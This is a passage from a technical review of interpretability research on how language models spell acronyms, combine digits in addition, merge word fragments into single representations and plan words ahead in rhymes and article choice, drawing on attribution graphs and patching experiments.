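If the letters act separately, removing any one of the three lowers the logit by 3. Removing all three at once lowers it by 9, the sum of the individual drops.

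If a conjunctive feature is active only when all three letters are present, removing any one letter lowers the logit by 7, with 3 from the letter and 4 from the conjunctive feature switching off. These three drops sum to 21, but removing all three letters together lowers the logit by only 13, because the sum counts the conjunctive feature three times. If the feature needs only D and A, the single drops are 7, 7 and 3, which sum to 17, again more than 13.

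Researchers who measured all eight combinations could also find out which letters the model joins. Let L stand for the logit with the listed letters present. The interaction between D and A is

L(D, A, G) − L(A, G) − L(D, G) + L(G)

This is 0 for separate letters and 4 with either kind of joining feature. Without the G, the same calculation is

L(D, A) − L(A) − L(D) + L(none)

It still gives 4 if the feature needs only D and A, but 0 if the feature needs all three letters. "BOMB" has four letters, so the full test would require 16 combinations.

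An attribution graph can't replace this experiment, because the edges into an output node always add up to its logit, even if the model joined all the letters several layers earlier. The evidence for separate letters in the "BOMB" graph is therefore that it has no joining feature, not that the contributions add up.

### What else can make the sums differ

A mismatch between the sums doesn't prove that a feature joins particular letters, since other nonlinear effects can produce the same pattern.

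A model might, for instance, have a feature that responds to any series of several initials and raises the logits of all acronym-like tokens. Removing any letter could switch it off. The results would then be 21 and 13 again, even though the feature does not encode which letters they were. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring the logit of "DAG" relative to that of an unrelated acronym-like token such as "TOP", which a general acronym feature should raise about equally.

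Removing the D also slightly changes how much the A and the G contribute, because of normalisation. With less information at "Digital", an attention head might attend more to "Analytics" and strengthen the A, which would make the drop from losing the D look too small. Researchers can freeze normalisation and attention, but then they are no longer measuring how the model normally responds.

Some effects work in the opposite direction and could hide a joining feature. Lindsey and colleagues often found features in late layers that activate just before a particular token and lower its logit. In the Dallas example, one such feature made "Austin" less likely even though it was the answer. The researchers suspect these features regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure.

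Suppose a feature of this kind lowers the logit for "DAG" by 2 when all three letters are present, and a joining feature raises it by 2 under the same condition. The two effects cancel, so each single removal lowers the logit by 3 and the total removal lowers it by 9, as would happen if the letters contributed independently. When the single drops add up to the total drop, this shows only that the joint effects on the logit cancel or don't exist.

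### What letters can't do separately

Adding up separate contributions has limits, one of which Ameisen and colleagues call the "parallelogram constraint". Under this constraint, a feature that is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no single feature can recognise "the sum is 5" from the separate numbers.

A feature for one spelling escapes the constraint, but a feature for a *meaning* usually doesn't. Take a feature for animals that is active on "CAT" and "DOG", and suppose its input is one amount for the first letter plus another for the rest of the word. Then

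input(C, AT) + input(D, OG) = input(C, OG) + input(D, AT)

If "CAT" and "DOG" both exceed the threshold, "COG" or "DAT" must exceed it too. To accept "CAT" and "DOG" but reject both "COG" and "DAT", the model first needs features for particular combinations of letters.

This may help explain how a model can write a word before it represents what the word is about. Separate letters are enough to make the right token more likely, but not to activate a feature for a whole topic, which has to respond to many differently spelled words. Once the word is in the input as a token, the model can look up its meaning as usual. This explanation is only a possibility, because a model could also detect a particular word from its letters and then retrieve its meaning.

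The output layer is freer than a single feature, because tokens compete there and no fixed threshold applies. Separate contributions can in principle even do addition. For the numbers x and y, give the token for each possible sum s the logit

2sx + 2sy − s²

Each number contributes to the logits separately, with no feature joining them. For 1 + 4, the tokens "4", "5" and "6" get logits of 24, 25 and 24. For 1 + 3, "4" gets 16, and "3" and "5" get 15. The correct sum always has the highest logit. So the output could be right without a joining feature, even where no feature could recognise the answer in one step. Experiments would be needed to show whether a model works this way.

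### Addition, where parallel paths do join

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" and found several parallel paths that later merge.

One path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Ameisen and colleagues call "_6 + _9" a lookup table feature because it maps a specific combination of inputs to its result, like an entry in a memorised addition table. Another path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for "add something near 57" activates a lookup feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92". A third path has intermediate precision. Together, the paths activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model writes "95".

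When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the 6 in "36" by reversing its features, the whole last-digit path of this circuit weakened, but "the sum is near 92" remained mostly intact. The model confidently answered "98", which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. Although 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since reversing the 9 gave "91" and not the "92" that 6 + 6 would suggest. Reversing the rough size features weakened the size estimate and left the last-digit path alone. Reversing "_6 + _9" itself spread the answer over a range of about five numbers.

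Another experiment tested this joining feature on a different kind of text. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, the model must complete a year that begins with "1". The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the "_6 + _9" feature is active. Lindsey and colleagues intervened on this feature, with the following results.

| Continuation after "1" | Normal | "_6 + _9" at −2 times its activity | "_6 + _9" reversed and "_9 + _9" added |
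|---|---|---|---|
| 995 | 98.6% | not in the top six | 18.2% |
| 997 | 0.1% | 54.8% | 7.2% |
| 993 | 0.1% | 22.2% | 2.2% |
| 998 | 0.1% | 8.5% | 66.6% |

Without the joining feature, the model still wrote a year in the 1990s but got the last digit wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues put in the feature for 9 + 9, the most likely year ended in 8, the correct last digit for that sum. Most of the influence went through later features for the sum.

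The evidence for joining is much better here than for "say DA_". When Ameisen and colleagues reversed "say DA_", the logit of "dag" hardly changed. They also didn't try an equivalent replacement, such as swapping in "say TO_" and checking whether the model switches to tokens that begin with "to".

Addition combines information in two ways, and spelling resembles only the second. To get from 6 and 9 to "ends in 5", a feature has to respond to a relation between the numbers, and the parallelogram constraint applies here. To get from "ends in 5" and "near 92" to "95", the model only needs the number that fits both descriptions. Spelling is like this second step because each letter restricts one position, with D restricting the first, A the second and G the third. The model has a feature for sums ending in 95, but the separate descriptions might have been enough without it.

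Joining also makes a result available to later layers. In another arithmetic prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to calculate (4 + 5) × 3. The graph contains a feature for 9 as an intermediate result, and the model answered "27" without first writing "9". If the effects of separate letters combine only in the logits, the model can't use the resulting word in this way, because no layers are left to process it.

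### Why did the two spelling cases look different?

Lindsey and colleagues compare "BOMB" with the acronym prompts and call the behaviour similar. The clearest difference is that the graph for "DAG" has a feature for writing the whole token, while the graph for "BOMB" has none. But the prompts, models and tools also differed.

| | "DAG" | "BOMB" |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
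| Transcoder features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Cue for joining initials | a bracket after a name | an instruction |
| Letters already written | N | none |
| Repeated letter in the answer | none | B |
| Groups labelled with a pair | "say DA_" | "say BO_", "say _OM_", "say B_M_" |
| Group for the whole word | "say DAG" | none |
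| Reported interventions on the letters | yes | none |

The choice of model is not an obvious explanation. The addition experiments show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can combine inputs, and Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure for addition in the 18-layer model. A difference in size also should not affect whether the initials are available. In the 16 open models that Acharya and colleagues tested, first-letter information at the word had no significant correlation with model size (r = −0.16). Information at the answer position did grow with size in two tasks, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.72, which if anything suggests that a larger model would do more letter processing just before the answer. However, neither Anthropic model was among the 16.

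The transcoder is a more serious candidate. Its relative error is almost twice as large for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the error nodes could more easily hide a joining feature. The transcoder could also have had the opposite effect for "DAG", where its sparsity penalty may have encouraged a pair feature that the model itself doesn't have.

Tokenization could affect which whole-word features exist. The lower-case labels in the diagram suggest a Caps Lock token like the 18-layer model's, in which case the model would use the same "bomb" token for the ordinary word and the acronym. "Say DAG" isn't specific to acronyms, and "bomb" is such a common word that a transcoder with 30 million features seems likely to have a comparable feature for it. Its absence from the graph would then mean that it was inactive or had too little influence to survive pruning. It might be inactive on a list of initials because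 it responds to the word's usual contexts, such as news reports.

The repeated B is a plausible cause of the trouble with the last letter. The model has to mark one B as first and the other as fourth. If attention heads copy nearly the same vector from "Babies" and "Block", only those marks distinguish the two. Lindsey and colleagues label the odd group with dots on both sides of the "b", which doesn't place the letter at the end of the word. An imprecise position would fit errors such as "BOMOB". Such errors resemble the "ADA" that the 18-layer model wrote when "Group" was suppressed, which had the right letters in the wrong places. The repeated B would explain a weak final letter, but not why the first three letters have no common feature.

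The cue probably matters too. Acronyms in brackets after a name are common in ordinary text, so features for frequent combinations such as "DA" are useful for a model to learn. Requests to join the initials of arbitrary words are much rarer. The "names → acronyms" group suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses some of its acronym mechanisms for such requests, but perhaps not the features for particular letter pairs.

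Neither graph shows how the attention heads find each word and keep the letters in order, so neither would show a difference there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) later introduced a way to break down attention as well, which could show whether the two B's are marked differently.

Separating these explanations would require changing one thing at a time in a single model. Researchers could instruct the model to give the initials of "Digital Analytics Group", present the same words as a name followed by a bracket, and then repeat both prompts with a list in which one initial occurs twice. Removing the letters in every combination would show whether the joint effects depend on the cue or on the repetition. Researchers could do this in open models with circuit-tracer or with Attribute, an attribution graph library from the research group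 EleutherAI. Lindsey and colleagues mention in a later review that Attribute also supports cross-layer transcoders.

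## When do models turn the pieces of a word into one representation?

Claude 3.5 Haiku could write "BOMB" without any feature for the whole word appearing in its graph. Reading seems to work differently. When a word is split into several tokens, models usually combine them into one representation within a few layers. For example, Llama 2 receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which suggests a compass direction.

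Combining the pieces of a word into one representation is called detokenization. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025), Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in 2022, when they found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian". Models might join the separate letters D, A and G in the same way.

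### An inner lexicon

In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan, Oren and colleagues took words that are single tokens for Llama2-7B and artificially split them into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". The tokenizer never splits "cats" this way, so this split did not appear in the model's training data. They compared the vector at the last piece with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. At layer 15 of 32, the closest embedding was the original word's more than 80% of the time, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer.

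Words without their own token have no embedding to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the last piece of each word and inserted it in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the correct word.

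Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an "inner lexicon", which is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary but doesn't cover every word. The 23% of words that failed the test are hard to interpret, because passing requires the model to write a word of several tokens from a single vector. It could fail to do that even when the word is in its lexicon.

They describe two steps. First, in the initial two or three layers, the word's last piece attends strongly to the earlier pieces, more than a single-token word attends to the token before it. This attention then falls by up to 90%. Second, from about layer 3 or 4, the MLPs begin to output vectors that resemble the whole word, and a few layers later the residual stream does too.

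To check that the MLPs matter, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, which affected about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs had almost no effect. Part of this drop follows from the method, because they removed whatever pointed towards the word and then measured how closely the vector pointed towards it. A test on the model's answers is more convincing. When they split a country's name in two, the model named the country's capital 88% of the time. This fell to 74% when they removed random MLP outputs and to 41% when they removed those that resembled the country's name.

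### The last piece loses its own identity

Another sign of detokenization is that information about the pieces disappears. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify a token, and the tokens just before it, from the vector at that token's position. At the last piece of a word or name, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. For instance, at "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes soon could not identify either "Star" or "Wars". Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the pieces as it forms a representation of the whole.

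They then used this erasure to search for the units that a model treats as words. Although erasure is clear on average, it detects individual words poorly. In 500 Wikipedia articles, their method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B, of which 44.9% were words or names of several tokens. But it found fewer than 2% of all such words in the articles, and only about 5% of the sequences it found for Llama-3-8B were words or names.

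Feucht and colleagues saw no such drop at pieces before the last one. This matters for acronyms because a word's initial is in its first piece. When GPT-2 predicts the W of "Wreck", its letter mover heads attend to " W" rather than "reck", so they read from a position that should still hold the letter. However, Feucht and colleagues tested only Llama models and probed for tokens, not letters.

### Pairs that share a piece

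Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, give the most detailed account of how the pieces come together. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they split single-token words artificially, mostly in Llama2-7B. They measure success with a score called canonicity:

canonicity = cosine similarity (vector at the last piece of the split word, vector at the intact word)

Both vectors come from layer 30 of 32. A canonicity of 1 means they point in the same direction, so the model ends up with nearly the same representation either way.

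The score is a good predictor of the model's next token. The model's top choice matched its choice after the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth. For example, when "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model continues with words like "technology", but when it is split into "advance" and "d", the model continues with "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

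Busigin and Pinter then built thousands of pairs of splits that share either their first or their last piece, where one split succeeds and the other fails. For each pair, they copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how much of the gap between the two runs this patch closed. For example, a patch would close 100% of the gap if it made "err + or" end up exactly as close to "poor" as "po + or" does.

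| | Same last piece | Same first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Successful split (canonicity) | po + or (0.91) | fo + lder (0.94) |
| Failed split (canonicity) | err + or (0.48) | fo + od (0.51) |
| Number of pairs | 6,409 | 6,254 |
| Gap closed by Layer 1 attention | 53% | 1% |
| Most that any one MLP closed | 28% (Layer 2) | 53% (Layer 1) |

The last position starts with the same "or" in "po + or" and "err + or", so information about the earlier piece can reach it only through attention. Patching the attention output of Layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) closed 53% of the gap, while the same output from an unrelated word closed only 8%. The patch also changed the model's predictions. After failed splits, the top next-token prediction matched the one after the successful partner's intact word 3.5% of the time without the patch and 27.6% with it. For successful splits, the match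 rate was 60.4%.

Attention brings nearly the same information from "fo" in "fo + lder" as in "fo + od", so patching it has no effect. Patching the Layer 1 MLP closed 53% of the gap. The two 53% figures come from different sets of pairs, so they don't add up to a full explanation. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention delivers a signal about the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

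The evidence for the attention step is cleaner than the evidence for the MLP step, because the MLP output from "fo + lder" contains information about "lder" as well as about any combination of the two pieces, and "lder" alone narrows down the word a great deal. Patching in the MLP output from another word that ends in "lder" would help separate these effects.

Most of the attention signal comes from three heads. One closes 17% of the gap alone and the other two together close 7%, but all three close 39%, well above the sum. Their output points only very slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. So attention supplies a small hint that depends on the earlier piece, rather than the finished word.

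### Longer words and other models

Models need more layers to combine a word split into more pieces, but not many more. Busigin and Pinter patched the whole residual stream at the word's last piece and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. This was Layer 2 for words of two pieces, Layer 5 for three and Layer 6 for six.

The middle pieces of a word pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the activity at all the middle pieces of a successful split with activity from its failed partner, canonicity fell by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words. In five-piece words, replacing the middle pieces together lowered canonicity by 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each one alone, so the pieces can partly compensate for each other. Each middle piece passes information along within two or three layers, starting about a layer later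 than the piece before it.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. The depth at which these steps occurred varied with how the model represents position. Six models use rotary encoding, which builds the distance between two tokens into the attention score, and these reached the 80% mark for two-piece words by Layer 3. Five models have a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, and reached it between Layers 5 and 10. BLOOM uses a third scheme and falls in between. GPT-J uses rotary encoding and GPT-Neo uses learned position vectors, but they share a tokenizer and training data. Patching the residual stream after Layer 1 closed 83% of the gap in GPT-J and 4% in GPT-Neo. GPT-J is also several times larger, but size didn't separate the rotary and learned-vector groups overall. Busigin and Pinter suspect that attention heads without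 direct access to relative position must first compute it, but they did not test this.

Busigin and Pinter could also predict from an early layer whether a split would succeed. They subtracted the average vector of failed splits from the average vector of successful ones, then scored new splits by how far they lay in that direction. At Layer 2 of Llama2-7B, this gave an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. But they compared only the top and bottom fifths of splits, and the 60% in the middle would be harder to classify.

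All these results are about words that also exist as a single token, because assessing canonicity requires a single-token version for comparison. Rare words, technical terms and most names have no such version. These are the words for which models need detokenization, but Busigin and Pinter say it's an open question whether the same mechanism handles them.

### Does the model look words up?

Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLPs as retrieving words from a lexicon, while Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP composes them continuously. Their main evidence comes from multiplying the Layer 1 MLP's output at the last piece by factors between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal factor of 1, then declined. They say the lack of a jump or plateau rules out a discrete lookup.

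That conclusion seems too strong. They scaled the vector after the MLP had produced it, and half of a vector has a smaller effect than the whole vector even if the MLP looked it up in a table. The smooth curve is good evidence that later layers don't snap to the nearest word, but it provides little evidence of how the Layer 1 MLP computed its output. To test that, researchers could gradually change the MLP's *input* from the signal for "err" to the signal for "po", one word pair at a time, and check whether the output changes gradually or switches abruptly.

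The two accounts are also closer than they sound. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because it combines several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. The timing is also less of a conflict, because Busigin and Pinter measure when the last piece carries enough information for later layers to finish the word, which can happen well before the vector resembles the word's embedding.

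A table of known token sequences can't be the whole mechanism, since models recover words from splits that never occur in training. But some form of memory seems necessary because, as Feucht and colleagues point out, the meaning of "patrolling" can't be worked out from "pat" and "rolling". Kaplan and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could distinguish real words from shuffled pieces with 89% accuracy using the last piece's vector at layer 13.

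Models may differ in how much they rely on memory. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) processed the two pieces of a word separately, added their vectors, and tested whether a single rotation could map these sums onto the vectors of the whole words. This worked well at every layer of Aya-expanse and Gemma 2, and at all but the last layers of Falcon and Qwen2.5. In two Llama 3 models, it worked only at the embedding layer, and only moderately. When the Llama models processed both pieces together, the match in their middle layers was much better. Peng and colleagues see this as a possible sign of memorisation, but it might instead mean that detokenization had already put the whole word into the last piece's vector, and therefore into the sum.

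### Words fed in letter by letter

Reading a word split into single letters is closer to the acronym problem. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* measured how many of the original tokens reappear inside a model that receives only letters. A token counts as recovered if its embedding is among the five closest to the vector at any position. The table gives the results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with the recovery score from each model's best layer.

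| Model | Tokens recovered | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, single letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9% | 88.6% | 52.8% |

Gemma recovers most words in its early layers. Llama recovers about a quarter of them early and most of the rest from the middle layers on. Longer tokens are generally harder to recover, especially for Qwen, which recovers 86% of two-letter tokens but 39% of those with five letters or more.

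The researchers also tested whether the models use the recovered words. From a given layer onwards, they removed the part of each letter's vector that points towards the word. Accuracy fell substantially when they started in the early layers but hardly at all when they started late. They also blocked attention between letters of the same word in the first five layers, and the models recovered fewer words. In a question about the capital of France, blocking attention only within "France" reduced the probability of "Paris" from 99.98% to 18%, with "Rome" at 17% and "Berlin" at 12%. The model still favoured capital cities but no longer reliably identified the country.

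Recovering words seems to help models cope with single letters, but it can't be the full explanation, because Qwen recovers fewer words than Llama yet loses far less accuracy. Qwen may represent words in a form that the test doesn't detect, or it may depend on them less.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found similar differences in a broader test. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance when words were split into single letters, Llama-3.1-8B kept 79.4% and OLMo2-7B kept 62.0%. Llama could usually recover a word split in an unusual way, but could barely distinguish it from a misspelling. It repeated such words correctly 92% of the time. When given one of them alongside a misspelled word and asked which was misspelled, it scored 55.8%, close to chance.

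Splitting text into single letters helps models with spelling tasks. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama a random five-letter acronym and asked for words with those initials. It succeeded 49.7% of the time with normal tokens and 57.4% with single letters. The task is the reverse of writing an acronym, but the result fits the other evidence that normal tokens hide letters.

English may be an unusually easy case. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated this kind of test in 27 languages. When the text was split into single letters, Llama-3.1-8B lost 41% of its performance on average, Gemma-3-12B 21% and Qwen3-8B 16%. Languages that the tokenizer already cuts into more pieces per word were more sensitive to unusual splits.

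### Wrong letters and wrong order

Typos make the task harder because the pieces no longer spell the word. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, Llama2-7B at its best layer recovered about 40% of words with a typo, half the rate for words split into pieces without one.

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, tried to separate the effect of a typo from the effect of splitting a word. For example, they compared the typo "youneg", which the tokenizer cuts into "you" and "neg", with the correct word "young" cut into "y" and "oung". They then looked for neurons that were more active with the typo. All the models had many such neurons in their middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late layers. These neurons also matter for clean text. In the smallest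 Gemma model, switching them off lowered accuracy from 86% to 73% on text with typos, and from 100% to 84% on clean text.

The order of the letters also matters. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words, for example turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp". They compared the vector at the last piece of the scrambled word with the vector for the intact word in three Llama models. After light scrambling, the two vectors were almost identical by the final layer, but when all the inner letters were scrambled, the similarity reached only about 0.5. Removing the surrounding sentence made little difference, so the models relied mainly on the letters.

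### Initials are not fragments

The pieces of a split word are adjacent tokens, in order. The initials of "Digital Analytics Group" are inside three different words, so the model has to extract them before combining them. Researchers have tested parts of this comparison, but not all of it.

Busigin and Pinter tested whether Layer 1 treats separate words like pieces of one word. They used 1,000 two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", and patched the Layer 1 attention output as before. With a measure that works for both cases, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for separate words. The separate words were also next to each other, so adjacency isn't enough to trigger the process. Unlike acronym prompts, though, these sequences included no request to join the words.

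There is also good evidence that distance matters. Kamoda and colleagues analysed the first attention layer of GPT-2 from its weights alone. Part of the attention score depends only on position and is higher for nearby tokens. Another part depends on the tokens themselves, and in some heads it is high for pairs that form a word. For example, when the current token is "iens", two heads rank " sap" highest of all possible earlier tokens, as in "sapiens". These heads favour nearby, related tokens, and the initials of an acronym are neither close together nor related in this way.

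Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of how models handle separated letters. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, they inserted invisible characters after every letter of maths problems. Qwen3-30B, answering without a reasoning stage, solved 94.1% of the normal problems and 91.4% when each letter was a separate token. It solved 43.4% with one invisible character after each letter and 4.7% with two. The distance between letters explains only part of this drop. In one comparison, the model solved 67.1% when all the inserted characters were the same and 2.2% when they came from a set of 256. It seems to cope much better with gaps if it can recognise what to ignore. In an acronym prompt, the gaps contain real words, which the model can't treat as noise.

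The rest of the comparison is inference. Timing is one reason to expect a different mechanism. The models with rotary encoding mostly finish detokenizing short words within the first few layers, whereas in the 18-layer model, features for single initials don't appear at the last position until layer 11. If that model also detokenizes early, these features appear too late to be used in that process. But nobody has measured detokenization in that model, and its later layers could contain a similar process.

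The two cases also differ in what the last position holds. In "po + or", the MLP combines a signal about "po" with the "or" already there. For "DAG", the last position holds the N, which isn't part of the answer token, so attention has to deliver every letter of that token, along with the letters' order. The pieces of a split word already have their order from their positions in the text.

No one seems to have run a direct test, which would give one model the same letters as adjacent tokens, as a comma-separated list, and as the initials of words. Researchers could then compare the vector at the last position in each case with the one the model computes when it reads the finished word.

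Once a model has written an acronym letter by letter, it can process the letters like the pieces of any other split word. For example, the "C", "K" and "L" that GPT-2 produces are then adjacent tokens in the right order. A model could therefore join the letters into a word-level representation just after writing them, even if it had no such representation while predicting them.

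## Do models ever choose a whole word before they start writing it?

The "BOMB" graph has no feature for the whole word. This is some evidence that the model didn't choose the word in advance, because the same method can find words before a model writes them. Lindsey and colleagues found one this way when they asked the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for a rhyme.

### "Rabbit" on the line break

The prompt was a request for a rhyming couplet, with the first line supplied: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

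In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active on the line break, before the second line begins. Features for the sound of "grab it" activate these candidates, which later feed "say rabbit" features at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line with no target until features for the rhyme and for the topic separately raised the logit of "rabbit" at the end. They propose this kind of constructive interference for "BOMB".

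To test the graph, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem. They tried this at each position in turn, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The "green" feature is also active when the model reads "green" in many kinds of text, even when the word is misspelled. It therefore fits the definition of a word-level representation much better than "say DAG" does.

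The planned word also influences the words that lead up to it. The "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which help produce "like a". When "rabbit" was suppressed, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the word's meaning and not just its spelling.

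Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder has no features for the other words, or the model doesn't always plan. The absence of a "BOMB" feature is therefore some evidence that the model had not represented the word, but the transcoder may also have no feature for it.

### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar behaviour in five Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They say a model engages in latent planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

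1. *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to write that word later than the next token.
2. *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" at the token "Texas" might cause the model to write "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would probably write "is" next even without that representation, so this example meets only the first condition.

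The "Say DAG" feature meets neither condition, because "dag" is the next token. A feature for "BOMB" would also meet neither condition if the model writes the word as one token. So a model could represent a whole word just before writing it without planning in this sense.

The conditions are about causes because a probe can predict future words that the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a new animal and trained probes on the prompt's last token to predict which animal would appear. In Llama-3 8B, the probes did fairly well in nearly every layer. But when the researchers replaced all the activity at that token with activity from another prompt, the models they tested switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time.

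### From "accountant" to "an"

The main test is a choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. The dataset has 458 such descriptions, and 105 of them need "an".

All five models chose the right article in more than 80% of the examples that called for "a", but only the 14-billion-parameter model passed 80% on those that called for "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a". When given the correct article, though, every model wrote the expected noun in most cases.

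In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph, "accountant" features are active on "is", before the model has written the article. They activate features for saying "an", which raise the logit for "an". Like the "green" features, the "accountant" features seem to represent the word in general, not just when the model is about to write it.

Hanna and Ameisen then selected planning features automatically. A feature qualified if it promoted the noun or the noun's beginning, or if the noun appeared in 5 of the 10 texts that activated the feature most. These criteria include some output features, such as "say acc", along with features for the word itself.

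Setting the selected features to zero on examples the models had got right made the correct article less probable. Multiplying the features by five on examples the models had got wrong made it more probable. Both effects occurred mainly on "an" examples, presumably because models write "a" by default. Zeroing randomly chosen features occasionally did harm, but amplifying them didn't help.

Most of the influence that a feature like "accountant" has on the choice of "an" must pass through other features, such as "say an". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the feature could instead select "an" directly, because the vector it writes happens to point towards "an" in the output vocabulary and the model already tends to write an article. They repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, which left only the direct effect on the logits. The effects were much weaker, and amplification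 now did harm as often as it helped.

The mechanism develops as models get larger. The smallest models rarely have any planning features active. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models have many more active when they correctly write "an" than when they fail to, and the 14-billion-parameter model has many active in both cases.

Results in other languages were mixed. The models used few planning features to choose between Spanish "el" and "la", and changing those features had little effect. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English uses "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In a test with ten sentences, the researchers replaced the planning features of one noun with those of another. The measure word changed to match the new noun more often in larger models, with the rate rising from 20% to 52%.

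### Is "an accountant" one long word?

A model might treat "an accountant" as a single word of several tokens. In that case, "an" would just be the first piece of that word, and writing it would involve no planning.

Hanna and Ameisen reply with a different task. If there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, the model should write "there is 1 dog", so it has to choose the verb before it writes the number. It's much less plausible that a model stores "is 1 dog left" as a word. The larger models have features for "1", and changing these features affects the choice of "is". Small models subtract correctly but write "there are 1 dog".

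The reply shows that stored phrases can't explain all the results, but they might still explain "an accountant". Another experiment is weak evidence against that explanation. When the researchers activated the noun features midway through unrelated stories, models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. If the models had stored the article and noun as one unit, the two should have appeared together more often.

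The objection hardly matters for spelling, because the model represents "accountant" before it writes any of that word's letters, whether "an" is a separate word or the first piece of a longer one.

### Rhyming without a chosen word

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. They collected 985 first lines and had the Qwen-3 models write the second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time.

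In most of the graphs examined, the larger models began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending direct attention back to the end of the first line, and attention heads carry information about the rhyme forward from there. The rhyme features represent sounds, so for a rhyme with "stayed", one feature may represent the vowel and another the final d. These features are more like the separate letters of "BOMB" than the whole word "rabbit", because each one narrows the options and the model need not have chosen a word.

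The researchers tested both conditions by suppressing a line's rhyme features and amplifying those from another couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. They then removed the last word from the original and altered second lines and had the model complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often after either line, so there was little sign that it had chosen the altered line's earlier words to fit the rhyme, as backward planning would require.

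A few couplets were exceptions. The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes had a "say night" feature active before it wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated features of this kind in stories, only about 10% of the model's outputs were coherent and contained both the word and a phrase adapted to it.

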